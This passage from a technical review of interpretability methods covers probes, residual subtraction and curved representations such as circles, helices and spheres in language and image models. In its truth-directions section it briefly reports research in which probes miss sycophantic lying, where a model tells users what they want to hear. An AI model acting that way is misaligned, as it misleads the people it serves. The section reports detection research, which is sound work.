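At the last token, probes for a circle of answers didn't work reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the inputs had been combined. The probes' failure at layer 18 is only weak evidence that the layer has no circle, because Feucht and colleagues searched only within the top five principal components, and in Mistral the answer-day circle became visible only after the inputs were subtracted.

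The swaps between tasks are much stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the answer subspace from a month prompt into an unrelated addition prompt, the model output the sum of month number and duration in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers, so the subspace must encode more than the answer month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month prompt, made the model output February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers had the predicted result at least 40% of the time.

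The model's mistakes fit the same account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but got 55% right when the sum was above 12. If the model were rotating around a circle, both cases should be equally easy. For "twenty months after October", the model gives a wrong month, but copying the activation into an addition prompt often reveals the correct sum of 30.

Circles do appear in the addition step, but their periods don't match a calendar's. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found that the model represents a sum on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the angle gives the last digit. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the feed-forward block, write to these circles. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain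 addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block cut it only to 86%.

The probes trained on plain sums could also steer the answers to calendar questions, although the researchers had to scale up the edit tenfold. The steering worked well on average but largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

Of the three calendar tasks, weekdays gave the least consistent results. Copying from weekday prompts into addition produced sums four too high, as if Monday were number 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday number 2. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, since its weekday answers depend on them, but they don't claim to know how it numbers the days. They also leave open how the model turns a sum into a day or month, the stage at which the answer circle forms.

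So the answer circle is probably real in both models, but in Llama it is a result of the calculation, not something the model calculates with. Mistral could work differently, since nobody has repeated the swaps there. Circles can still affect the answer, because both families of model have a circle for the starting day at an earlier stage, and editing it changes the output.

EVR with one-hot codes was also poorly suited to finding an intermediate sum. The sum is the day's number plus the duration, so the two one-hot codes can reproduce it exactly, and subtracting them removes any direction along which the activation grows linearly with the sum. The circles of period 2, 5 or 10 would mostly survive. In a residual RGB plot, they would give different colours to the diagonals for sums of 3 and 10, which both mean Wednesday if Monday is 1. A pure code for the answer day would give both diagonals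 the same colour. The choice of functions to subtract therefore partly determines which algorithms can be detected in the residual.

### Checks on the subtraction

Some residuals come from a bad fit. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, looked for the linear map that best predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. For the second block of GPT-2, a small language model, 3,000 steps of gradient descent reached an R² of only about 0.25, while exact least squares reached 0.95 on the same data. Gradient descent was very slow because some of the block's coordinates vary far more than others. Stopping early would have left a large residual consisting mostly of linear structure, so an exact solution is safer where one is available.

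Overfitting, by contrast, removes too much. Even p regressors unrelated to the activations explain about p/(n − 1) of the variance in the n examples used for the fit. For the weekday prompts, with 12 free regressors and 49 examples, that is a quarter. Fitting the regression on some of the inputs and computing residuals only for the others avoids this problem. With one-hot codes this is possible even on a small grid, because each day and each duration still occurs in the prompts used for the fit. Engels and colleagues describe no such split for EVR. Their circle doesn't depend on one, but without it, small gains in R² may only reflect overfitting.

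Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, compared the two ways of fitting the regression, using networks that predict the properties of molecules. He subtracted from their activations whatever a molecule's chemical composition could predict. Probes on the residual scored 0.04 higher in R² on average when he fitted the regression separately within each fold of the data than when he fitted it once on all the data, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

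A probe might get worse after the subtraction just because the regression removed a large part of the activation, regardless of which part. Held-out data can't rule this out, so Barenholtz (2026) used two comparisons to address it in *World Properties without World Models*. He wanted to know how far probes for a place's location or the date of a person's death rely on information already available in static word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near a given word and don't change with context. He fitted a map from the embeddings to language-model activations on training items, then probed the predicted part and the residual separately.

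For a variance-matched null, the researcher removes random directions until they account for the same share of variance as the real subtraction. If the probe's performance drops as much as it did after the real subtraction, the drop reflects only the amount of variance removed. The null usually can't also match the number of directions removed, because a random direction carries an average share of the variance, while a good regression finds directions that carry more.

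For a shuffled null, the researcher gives each item another item's regressors, so that Paris might get the embedding for Lima, and repeats the whole analysis. The shuffle preserves the number of regressors and the correlations among them, and breaks only their connection with the activations. Any effect that persists is an artefact of the procedure. The chance gains in the table of attention heads are a calculated version of the same test.

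In Barenholtz's study, the real subtraction removed most of the probes' accuracy, while both nulls left it almost unchanged. The loss was therefore specific to what the embeddings and the activations share.

### Why flexible probes mislead on a residual

Besides plotting a residual, a researcher can probe it for a second property. Steier subtracted composition (the proportions of five elements and the number of atoms) in order to probe the residual, mainly for the energy gap between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals. Composition alone predicts this gap with an R² of 0.39. Linear probes on the residual scored between 0.08 and 0.53 across ten networks, and most of the difference came from what the networks had been trained to predict. One architecture scored 0.53 when trained on the gap and 0.31 when trained on total energy.

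Steier first tried a more flexible probe, gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. He tested it on the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which the residual should no longer contain. This mass is a weighted sum of the element proportions, so the regression had removed all linear information about it. On six networks, linear probes scored about zero, while the trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

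The trees exploited the nonlinear dependence that least squares leaves in a residual. The three-coordinate example needs only one more coordinate to show how complete the recovery can be. Let z again be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the activation contain z, z² and z³. Regressing on z removes the first coordinate entirely. It leaves z² − 1/3 in the second, and in the third it removes the best linear fit, 0.6z, leaving

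z³ − 0.6z = z(z² − 0.6).

Both remainders have zero correlation with z, so a linear probe on them scores zero. But the first remainder gives z², and dividing the second remainder by z² − 0.6 then gives z. A flexible probe can therefore recover almost perfectly the variable that the subtraction was meant to remove.

The residual still contained information about composition, and the trees detected it. The error would have been to treat their score as a measure of something else. If Steier had used trees for the orbital gap, which composition also predicts, he could have mistaken nonlinear information about composition for the networks' knowledge of molecular shape. He therefore recommends linear probes for residuals, although a linear probe can score zero on a variable that the residual still encodes nonlinearly.

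Comparing items with identical known variables avoids part of the problem. Steier took pairs of isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, and trained a linear classifier on the difference between their residuals to pick the one with the larger orbital gap. Both molecules in a pair have the same composition, so composition can't help the classifier, even nonlinearly. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 94.6% across seven networks, against 52.5% for the part of the activation that composition predicts. The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because the 38,784 pairs came from only 1,931 molecules. Each molecule occurs in about 40 pairs, so a random split of pairs puts the same molecule in both training and test data.

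### Residuals without a simple pattern

The weekday residual was unusually easy to interpret because the inputs formed a small, complete grid, the researchers could guess which variable was missing, and that variable dominated the residual. Residual analyses of broader data have found less.

The image counterpart of the weekday regression assigns a vector to each value of each concept, such as the kind of object or its colour, and adds the vectors. Anything that depends on a particular combination of values stays in the residual. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that under certain conditions a good model should have no such residual. They assume yes-or-no concepts and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. If those classifiers classify every unseen combination correctly,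 and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on, then the representation must be an exact sum of one part per concept, and the parts for different concepts must be perpendicular.

CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models, fit this additive form only partly. Uselis and colleagues report that the models that fit it better also did better on unseen combinations. This is a correlation, but it counts against the idea that the non-additive remainder lets these models handle new combinations, and a large remainder may simply be a shortcoming of the model.

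Whipp got a more direct null result from language models. For each of the 36 feed-forward blocks in three small models, he found the best linear prediction of the block's output from its input and subtracted it from the actual output. The linear part explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance on held-out text, and this share sometimes differed greatly between nearby blocks. He then tested whether the remainder consists of simple products, in which the block multiplies one weighted sum of its inputs by another. He added 16 such products to the exact linear map and trained them to predict what it had missed.

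The products recovered very little. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain was also unrelated to the size of the remainder, with a correlation of 0.004 across the 36 blocks. In one block, 61% of the variance was unexplained, and the products recovered less than half a percentage point. Whipp concludes that the remainder involves higher-order interactions or is spread over many small ones.

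The second possibility is more plausible than the null result might suggest. In one of the three models, each feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden units, and each unit is designed to multiply two signals after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. If those units contribute about equally, 16 products can't capture much of the total, however simple each unit is.

The 28 addition neurons in Llama show that a product of two signals can be rare and still matter. Feucht and colleagues examined the signals from the starting point and the duration separately, and found that about 17 of these neurons multiply them on calendar questions. They found the neurons because they already knew which sum to look for. Whipp scored his products by how well they fit ordinary Wikipedia text on average, so a mechanism that matters mainly for arithmetic would add almost nothing to the score.

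## Extra dimensions: curves and circles that one direction misses

The circle of answer days takes up two dimensions, so a probe with a single direction misses part of it. But most of what a probe misses is unrelated to its target. In the three-coordinate example, the height of the parabola depends on the target, so it seems natural to count it as part of the target's representation and to treat the hidden flag as separate. Engels and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition.

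### When two dimensions belong to one feature

Under this definition, a multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups in one of two ways. The feature is separable if the groups are statistically independent. It is a mixture if some of the points lie on a flat slice where one group is constant and the rest lie elsewhere. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

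When points in a plane fill a square, their horizontal positions give no information about their vertical ones, so the cloud is separable. Engels and colleagues suggest that latitude and longitude might behave this way. In a plus sign, every point lies on one of two lines, so the cloud is a mixture of two one-dimensional features that never occur together. A circle is neither separable nor a mixture. On a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, a point with horizontal coordinate 0.6 must have vertical coordinate 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

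Real activations are noisy, so the researchers measure how close a cloud comes to each kind of split. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one number reveals about another, and is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band,

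|v·f + c| < ε √(average of (v·f + c)²),

where f is a point, the search is over v and c, and ε is 0.1. For the plus sign, a band along one arm holds more than half the points. For a perfect circle, the best band hugs the edge and holds about 22%. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Both indices depend on which inputs the researcher samples. If a sample contains only coastal towns on a round island, their latitudes and longitudes form a ring, and a code that was separable for the whole world becomes irreducible. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical and doesn't depend on how the model uses a feature.

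### Finding circles and testing their use

To search for such features without labels, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in an SAE's dictionary by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. An SAE is penalized for each direction it uses, so it tends to cover a circle with many neighbouring directions instead of two that are always active. The researchers rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed rings. A score combining the two indices ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no clear interpretation, and the researchers don't know whether interpretable multi-dimensional features are rare or their method misses them.

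GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle, but it answers only 8 of the 49 weekday arithmetic questions correctly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) attributes curved representations to symmetries in the statistics of language, which would explain why a model can acquire the circle without learning to calculate with it.

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which do better on these questions, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle for the starting day affects the answer. They gave each day a number α and trained a linear map from the top five principal components to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). They then moved an activation to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day,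 and it usually worked better than copying only the top five components.

Another experiment used points inside and outside the circle, which correspond to no real day. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell slightly to the Sunday side of Monday, so the positions between days have a sensible meaning.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane the researchers found by clustering SAE directions worked nearly as well as the trained circle. It also transferred better between layers. Two layers earlier, the edit based on the SAE plane still worked, while the one based on the trained circle had almost no effect.

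Averaging out the rest of the activation shows that the model can get the starting day from the circle alone. It doesn't rule out another copy of the day in the model, or show that the model calculates by rotation. The swaps by Feucht and colleagues are evidence against rotation in Llama.

### A character counter that looks like a straight line

The clearest case of a good probe missing a curve comes from a more ordinary task, determining when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. Tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so the model has to count the characters since the last line break, estimate the line width and work out whether the next word fits.

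A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. But the average layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages.

They also trained a 150-way classifier, with a separate probe for each count. Its root mean squared error was about 5 characters, and six components captured 82% of the variance of its weight vectors. This is no more accurate than the single direction, whose R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters if counts are spread evenly along lines of 15 to 150 characters. But the 150 probes also show a pattern in their responses. Each responds most strongly near its own count and more weakly further away, but then the response rises again. This "ringing" appears as faint bands on either side of the main diagonal in a plot of probes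 against counts.

Ringing arises when a model has to fit many distinguishable values into few dimensions. Suppose that each count's vector should resemble those of its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions. To see what happens in five, Gurnee and colleagues arranged the counts in a circle, which avoids end effects, and kept the five strongest components of the desired similarities. On a circle, these are a constant and the sines and cosines of the two slowest waves. If each count should resemble only its very nearest neighbours, the waves have almost equal weights, and the similarity between counts separated by an angle t is close to

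s(t) = (1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t) / 5.

This falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at 72° and −0.25 near 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. A few slow waves can't add up to one narrow peak without smaller peaks elsewhere, which are called ringing. On a straight line, a probe's response would only rise or only fall as the count increased, so ringing is evidence of a curve that bends back and forth.

Such a curve helps the model tell nearby counts apart. To place 150 counts on a line with a gap δ between neighbours, the model would need activations that differ in length by about 150δ. A transformer also rescales activations before using them, which would shrink many of these differences. On a curve in six dimensions, neighbouring counts can be well separated while all the activations have similar lengths.

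The extra dimensions also make comparison easier. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying linear functions of their activations. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. With two curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest just before the line runs out. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, raising the best cosine similarity between count and width probes from about 0.25 to nearly 1. One such head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

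Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Deleting it mainly damaged predictions of line breaks, and replacing its contents with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Both interventions changed all six dimensions at once, so the evidence that the model needs more than the probe's direction comes mostly from the attention heads.

Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They discovered the curve only after using sparse features, found without labels, to identify which quantities to look for.

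### Digits and helices

Research on numbers followed a similar path. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that earlier linear probes predicted a number's value with a high correlation but were seldom exactly right. These results are compatible because, for numbers up to 2,000, a typical error of 5 still gives an R² above 0.9999, but if the errors are roughly normal, rounding gives the right number only about 8% of the time.

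Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had processed a digit incorrectly. A noisy representation of magnitude should instead produce many near misses. They therefore trained a separate circular probe for each digit, with the ten digit values spaced evenly around a circle. These probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases were less than 20% accurate.

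A single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time, but this is a much harder test than a ten-position circle because neighbouring positions are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36°. The failure shows that the large circle isn't precise enough for arithmetic, but the model could still represent rough magnitude.

Levy and Geva also moved digits to the opposite side of their circles, which should change a digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. When asked to add zero to the edited number, the model gave exactly the intended result in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An edit along a linear value direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles influence the answer, but the low rate of exact success suggests that they are not the only representation of the number.

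Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles into one formula. They fitted the activation for a number a as

x(a) ≈ C B(a),

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)),

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C contains a direction in activation space for each function. With one period this is an ordinary helix, which advances along a line while it turns. With four periods, four circles share the line. Feucht and colleagues found circles with the same periods for sums in Llama.

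A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses this structure. To test whether it does, the researchers ran GPT-J, an open language model, on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted activation for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the model's raw score for the right answer, at the best layer for each method.

| Replacement activation | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
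|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation for the right number | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Top principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the full effect and the polynomial 37%, even though the polynomial includes the value a itself. Adding the line to the circles helps only a little. The direction a linear value probe would find is a small part of what the model uses for addition, though magnitude may still matter because the period-100 circle also carries it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that deleting the helix was about as damaging as deleting the whole activation. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix does worse than the principal components, so the helix formula misses some of the structure the model uses there.

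### Reading the chord and missing the arc

Curvature also leaves traces in the target error. A linear probe measures positions along a straight line through activation space. For two points on a curve, it can therefore measure at most the chord, which is shorter than the arc between them. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a study of probes for demographic information, apply this to two groups on a sphere of curvature κ. If the groups are a distance r apart along the surface, their straight-line distance is

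(2/√κ) sin(√κ r/2).

This never exceeds the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ, so with a fixed amount of noise, curvature limits how well a linear probe can separate the groups.

For a numerical target, even strong curvature may barely lower a linear probe's R². Let z be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the activation lie on a half-circle, x = (sin(πz/2), cos(πz/2)). The best linear probe is ẑ = (8/π²) sin(πz/2), and its R² is 96/π⁴, or 0.986, almost the same as the character-count probe's. The errors still follow a regular pattern, with predictions up to 0.08 too far from zero in the middle of each half of the range and 0.19 too close to zero at the ends.

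A plot of the errors against the predictions shows this S-shape, although the two are uncorrelated. Plotting the errors against the true values is less reliable, because noise pulls the predictions for extreme values toward the average even when the representation is straight.

In real data, local bending can have a very small effect. Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, fitted probes for properties such as brightness and stellar mass to image-model representations of 86,471 galaxies. They estimated how the surface these representations form bends around each of 512 galaxies, then let the probe's weights adjust to the bending in each neighbourhood. On their main image model, this raised R² within neighbourhoods by 0.006 to 0.010 on held-out galaxies, and less than half of the gain came from curvature.

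A probe that is linear in activation space still bends when restricted to a curved surface, and the bend that comes from the surface often matches how the target varies. Removing this bend altogether usually made the local fit worse. With tuned probes, keeping it gave a better fit in 93% to 100% of neighbourhoods, depending on the image model and the property.

The small gain has a mathematical explanation. Within a neighbourhood of size s, the average squared error is approximately

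(average error)² + s²(slope mismatch)² + ½ s⁴(curvature mismatch)².

The curvature term shrinks fastest as the neighbourhood gets smaller. On the half-circle, much of the error from global curvature would appear in the first two terms, because the probe's predictions have the wrong offset and slope in different places. The correction in the galaxy study held the slope fixed, so curvature could cause more error than that correction removed.

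### More than one direction for truth

Concepts without an obvious numerical scale can also require several directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained one direction for "is true" and another for "is false" in each of 16 language models. If a single axis separated true statements from false ones, as researchers have often hoped to find, the two directions would be opposite. They were not, and together they spanned a plane. Estimation noise could explain part of this, since two noisy probes for opposite ends of one axis would also not be exactly opposite.

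Later work describes a range of truth directions, some more general than others, instead of one fixed axis. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes transferred well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well, so a shared direction exists even though probes trained on one kind can miss it. Directions specific to one kind of truth steered the model more effectively than the shared one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer also depends on the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task.

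These results show that one truth probe can miss relevant directions, but they don't establish that the model has an irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. The directions for general truth and for a particular kind of lie could equally be separate features.

### Tools that look for the curve directly

Several recent methods fit the shape of a representation along with the probe. The 150-way classifier for character counts resembles one of these, the linear field probe, which Yocum, Allen and colleagues introduced in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. A linear field probe has a separate direction for each value of a variable, and researchers can then study how the direction changes with the value.

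In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Probes for nine different means reached 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. The probes' directions changed smoothly with the mean, so the researchers could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400.

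Sarfati and colleagues found evidence of curvature in a steering experiment. When they moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions at 500 were much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. They also take it as a sign of curvature that a probe that separated two neighbouring means did not separate pairs further away. This is weak evidence, because a threshold between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side even if the means lay on a straight line.

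Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, doesn't fix the target in advance. His Manifold Probe searches for a smooth function f of the known value z, together with probe weights w and an intercept b, to minimize the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)².

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, so it cannot be constant. The method then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the three-coordinate example, it would recover both z and z² perfectly and leave out the flag. Regressing the activations on these functions would reconstruct the parabola.

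In Llama 2-7B, Modell applied the method to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The most predictable function was almost the year itself, which an ordinary probe would also find, but further functions roughly separated the decades. After Modell rotated the functions to make them easier to interpret, the probe predicted the decade functions with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on held-out works. Adding points from the fitted curve to the activations shifted the model's answers towards chosen years. Modell compared the edited model only with the unedited one, so the test doesn't show that the curve steers better than one direction would. The method also assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the activation, but release dates and genres are related, so some of the apparent time curve could reflect genre.

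Supervised multi-dimensional scaling starts from a proposed shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, specify the distance dᵢⱼ that each pair of values should have on, say, a line or a circle. They fit a linear map W that makes distances between activations match, then measure the mismatch on held-out data:

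stress = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

Representations of dates of the year fitted a circle best when the question was who was born first. When the question was about seasons, the same dates formed clusters by the end of the prompt. Adding noise to as few as two of the fitted dimensions reduced accuracy, while adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

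| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear field probe | Examples grouped by value | How the readout direction changes with the value | Needs enough examples of each value |
| Manifold Probe | Values and a flexible set of smooth functions | Which functions are linearly readable, and the curve they form | May need tens of thousands of examples and can absorb correlated properties |
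| Supervised scaling | Values and a list of candidate shapes | Which proposed shape fits best | Cannot find a shape outside the list |

Several shapes often had similar stress scores, so Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data many times to tell them apart. They suggest that a model may represent the same values with more than one valid shape. In three models, a sphere fitted the locations of cities better than a flat map did, but by small margins.

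In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that most of the open models they tested, which have around 100 billion parameters, represent positions in the night sky on a sphere. In all but one model, the fitted map also predicted the positions of held-out objects. It explained up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors as low as 12–21°. They checked that the sphere wasn't a by-product of a correlated flat representation, and they describe it as the first known curved, irreducible feature with more than one intrinsic dimension.

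## Clusters and gaps in the representation

A curve or sphere fitted through a set of activations also covers the space between them, where the network may never produce an activation. Similarly, a linear probe can output any number in a range, but its score depends only on the test inputs, which may fall into a few groups with nothing in between. In the three-coordinate example, deleting every point with |z| below 0.2 left a negative group and a positive group. Their averages are −0.6 and 0.6, and the variance within each is 0.8²/12, or about 0.053, out of a total of 0.413. A linear probe for z would therefore reach an R² of 0.87 even if the network represented only the sign of z.

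The same calculation works for any grouping. The share of the target's variance that lies between groups is

η² = (variance of the group averages) / (total variance of the target),

where larger groups count for more. This is also the R² of a predictor that knows each item's group and always outputs the group's average. If η² is close to 1, a high probe score is weak evidence that the network represents anything finer than the groups.

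### Probes for latitude, longitude and dates

The best-known probes of this kind are for place and time. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models. They used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict latitude and longitude, or year of death, from the activation at the last token of each name. With the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.911 for coordinates and 0.835 for year of death on held-out names. Small neural networks did hardly better, at 0.926 and 0.839. For places within New York City, the linear probe's R² was only 0.36.

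Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction u꜀ for each country c, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another, and the activation for a place contains its country's direction. Let φ꜀ be the average latitude of country c. A probe with weights

w = φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + φ₃u₃ + …

then outputs the average latitude of the right country for every place. The model has no map in this case, only a list of countries, and the probe has learned the geography from the researcher's labels.

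To test this, they left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest and predicted the locations of places in the missing country. For each place, they calculated the proximity error, which is the fraction of places whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random predictions would average 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right position relative to others but not in the right absolute position. When the researchers left out historical figures from one century, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

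This rules out the simplest version of the objection, because a probe can't learn to use a perpendicular direction that is absent from its training data, but it doesn't rule out groups that cross borders. A direction for West Africa would put Ghana in roughly the right place even if the training data contained no Ghanaian towns. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this and suspect that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a combination of the nearest ones.

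### How much the group labels explain

Barenholtz tested the same places and people on the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and on Pythia-2.8B, another open model. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. This is about what we would expect, because deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole dataset, and the square of that ratio is 0.4%. A predictor given only the correct country or century would therefore beat the Llama probes, which scored 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

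He then regressed the activations on a one-hot code for country or century and fitted new probes to the activation residual. The regression explained 20–25% of the activation variance for places and less than 4% for people. The new probes had an R² of 0.01 or less on every target in both models.

The same collapse would happen if the activations consisted only of latitude and longitude, so it is not strong evidence for groups. Regression on a one-hot code makes the average residual zero in every group, so a linear probe on the residual can only predict variation within groups. Its R² is therefore at most 1 − η², which is about 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death.

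### Order within countries and centuries

A more useful measure is whether the probe orders items correctly within their group. Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. With the group code subtracted from Llama's activations, new probes reached a within-country correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, but the within-century correlation for year of death was only 0.13.

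The ordinary probes on the full activations did worse within countries, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.23. Predicting within-country differences better would have improved their overall fit very little, since those differences make up only 3% or 4% of the variance the probes were trained to predict. The subtraction revealed an order in the activations that the original probes had mostly failed to capture.

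Weak order within a group doesn't prove that the representation is made of groups, because a smooth but blurred timeline would also put people who died in the same century in nearly random order. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the probe reads a smooth code, and its errors are equally large everywhere. If V is the target's total variance, the prediction is R² times the true value plus a constant and noise of variance R²(1 − R²)V. Within groups, the true values have variance (1 − η²)V. The expected within-group correlation is therefore

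r = √[ (1 − η²) / ( (1 − η²) + (1 − R²)/R² ) ].

The table compares this estimate with the correlations Barenholtz measured for the ordinary probes. GloVe is a set of static word embeddings.

| Representation | Latitude (expected / measured) | Longitude (expected / measured) | Year of death (expected / measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
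| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For year of death, the measured values match what a blurred timeline would give, so the poor order within centuries is not evidence that the representation groups dates by century. For places, the measured values are clearly lower than a smooth map would give. This suggests that the place probes rely heavily on country membership, though the estimate is rough because real errors are not equally large everywhere.

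Barenholtz also held out whole continents. Every representation he tested then predicted the missing coordinates worse than a constant guess, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama. A probe that read a flat map should have extrapolated well, so this is evidence against a flat map, but not against a curved one, where a linear probe can also extrapolate badly. Suppose a network placed cities on a perfect sphere, and a linear longitude probe was fitted to places spread evenly along the equator from 20° west to 180° east. At 90° west, the probe would be wrong by about 157°. Llama's median error when the Americas were held out was 152°.

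The representation seems to lose its geographic order at the scale of a city. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that clusters of activations for locations in Los Angeles were scattered almost at random across the city. After some kinds of training on locations, the clusters formed continuous regions. The New York probe's weak performance fits this pattern, but many places in that dataset are obscure, and the model may not have learned their locations.

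### Static word embeddings as a baseline

Vocabulary differs by country and century, so a probe may not need a language model. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found that static embeddings predicted the coordinates of cities about as well as the small language models of the time. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the language models' weak results to the models' small size, but did not test static embeddings on their own data.

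Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings. Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The embeddings of eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western place names were closer to the names of American universities. Together, these words help to sort places by region, though none of them gives a coordinate.

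Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two people with the same name, so he also used vectors trained separately for each Wikipedia article. The table covers only the items that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
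| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

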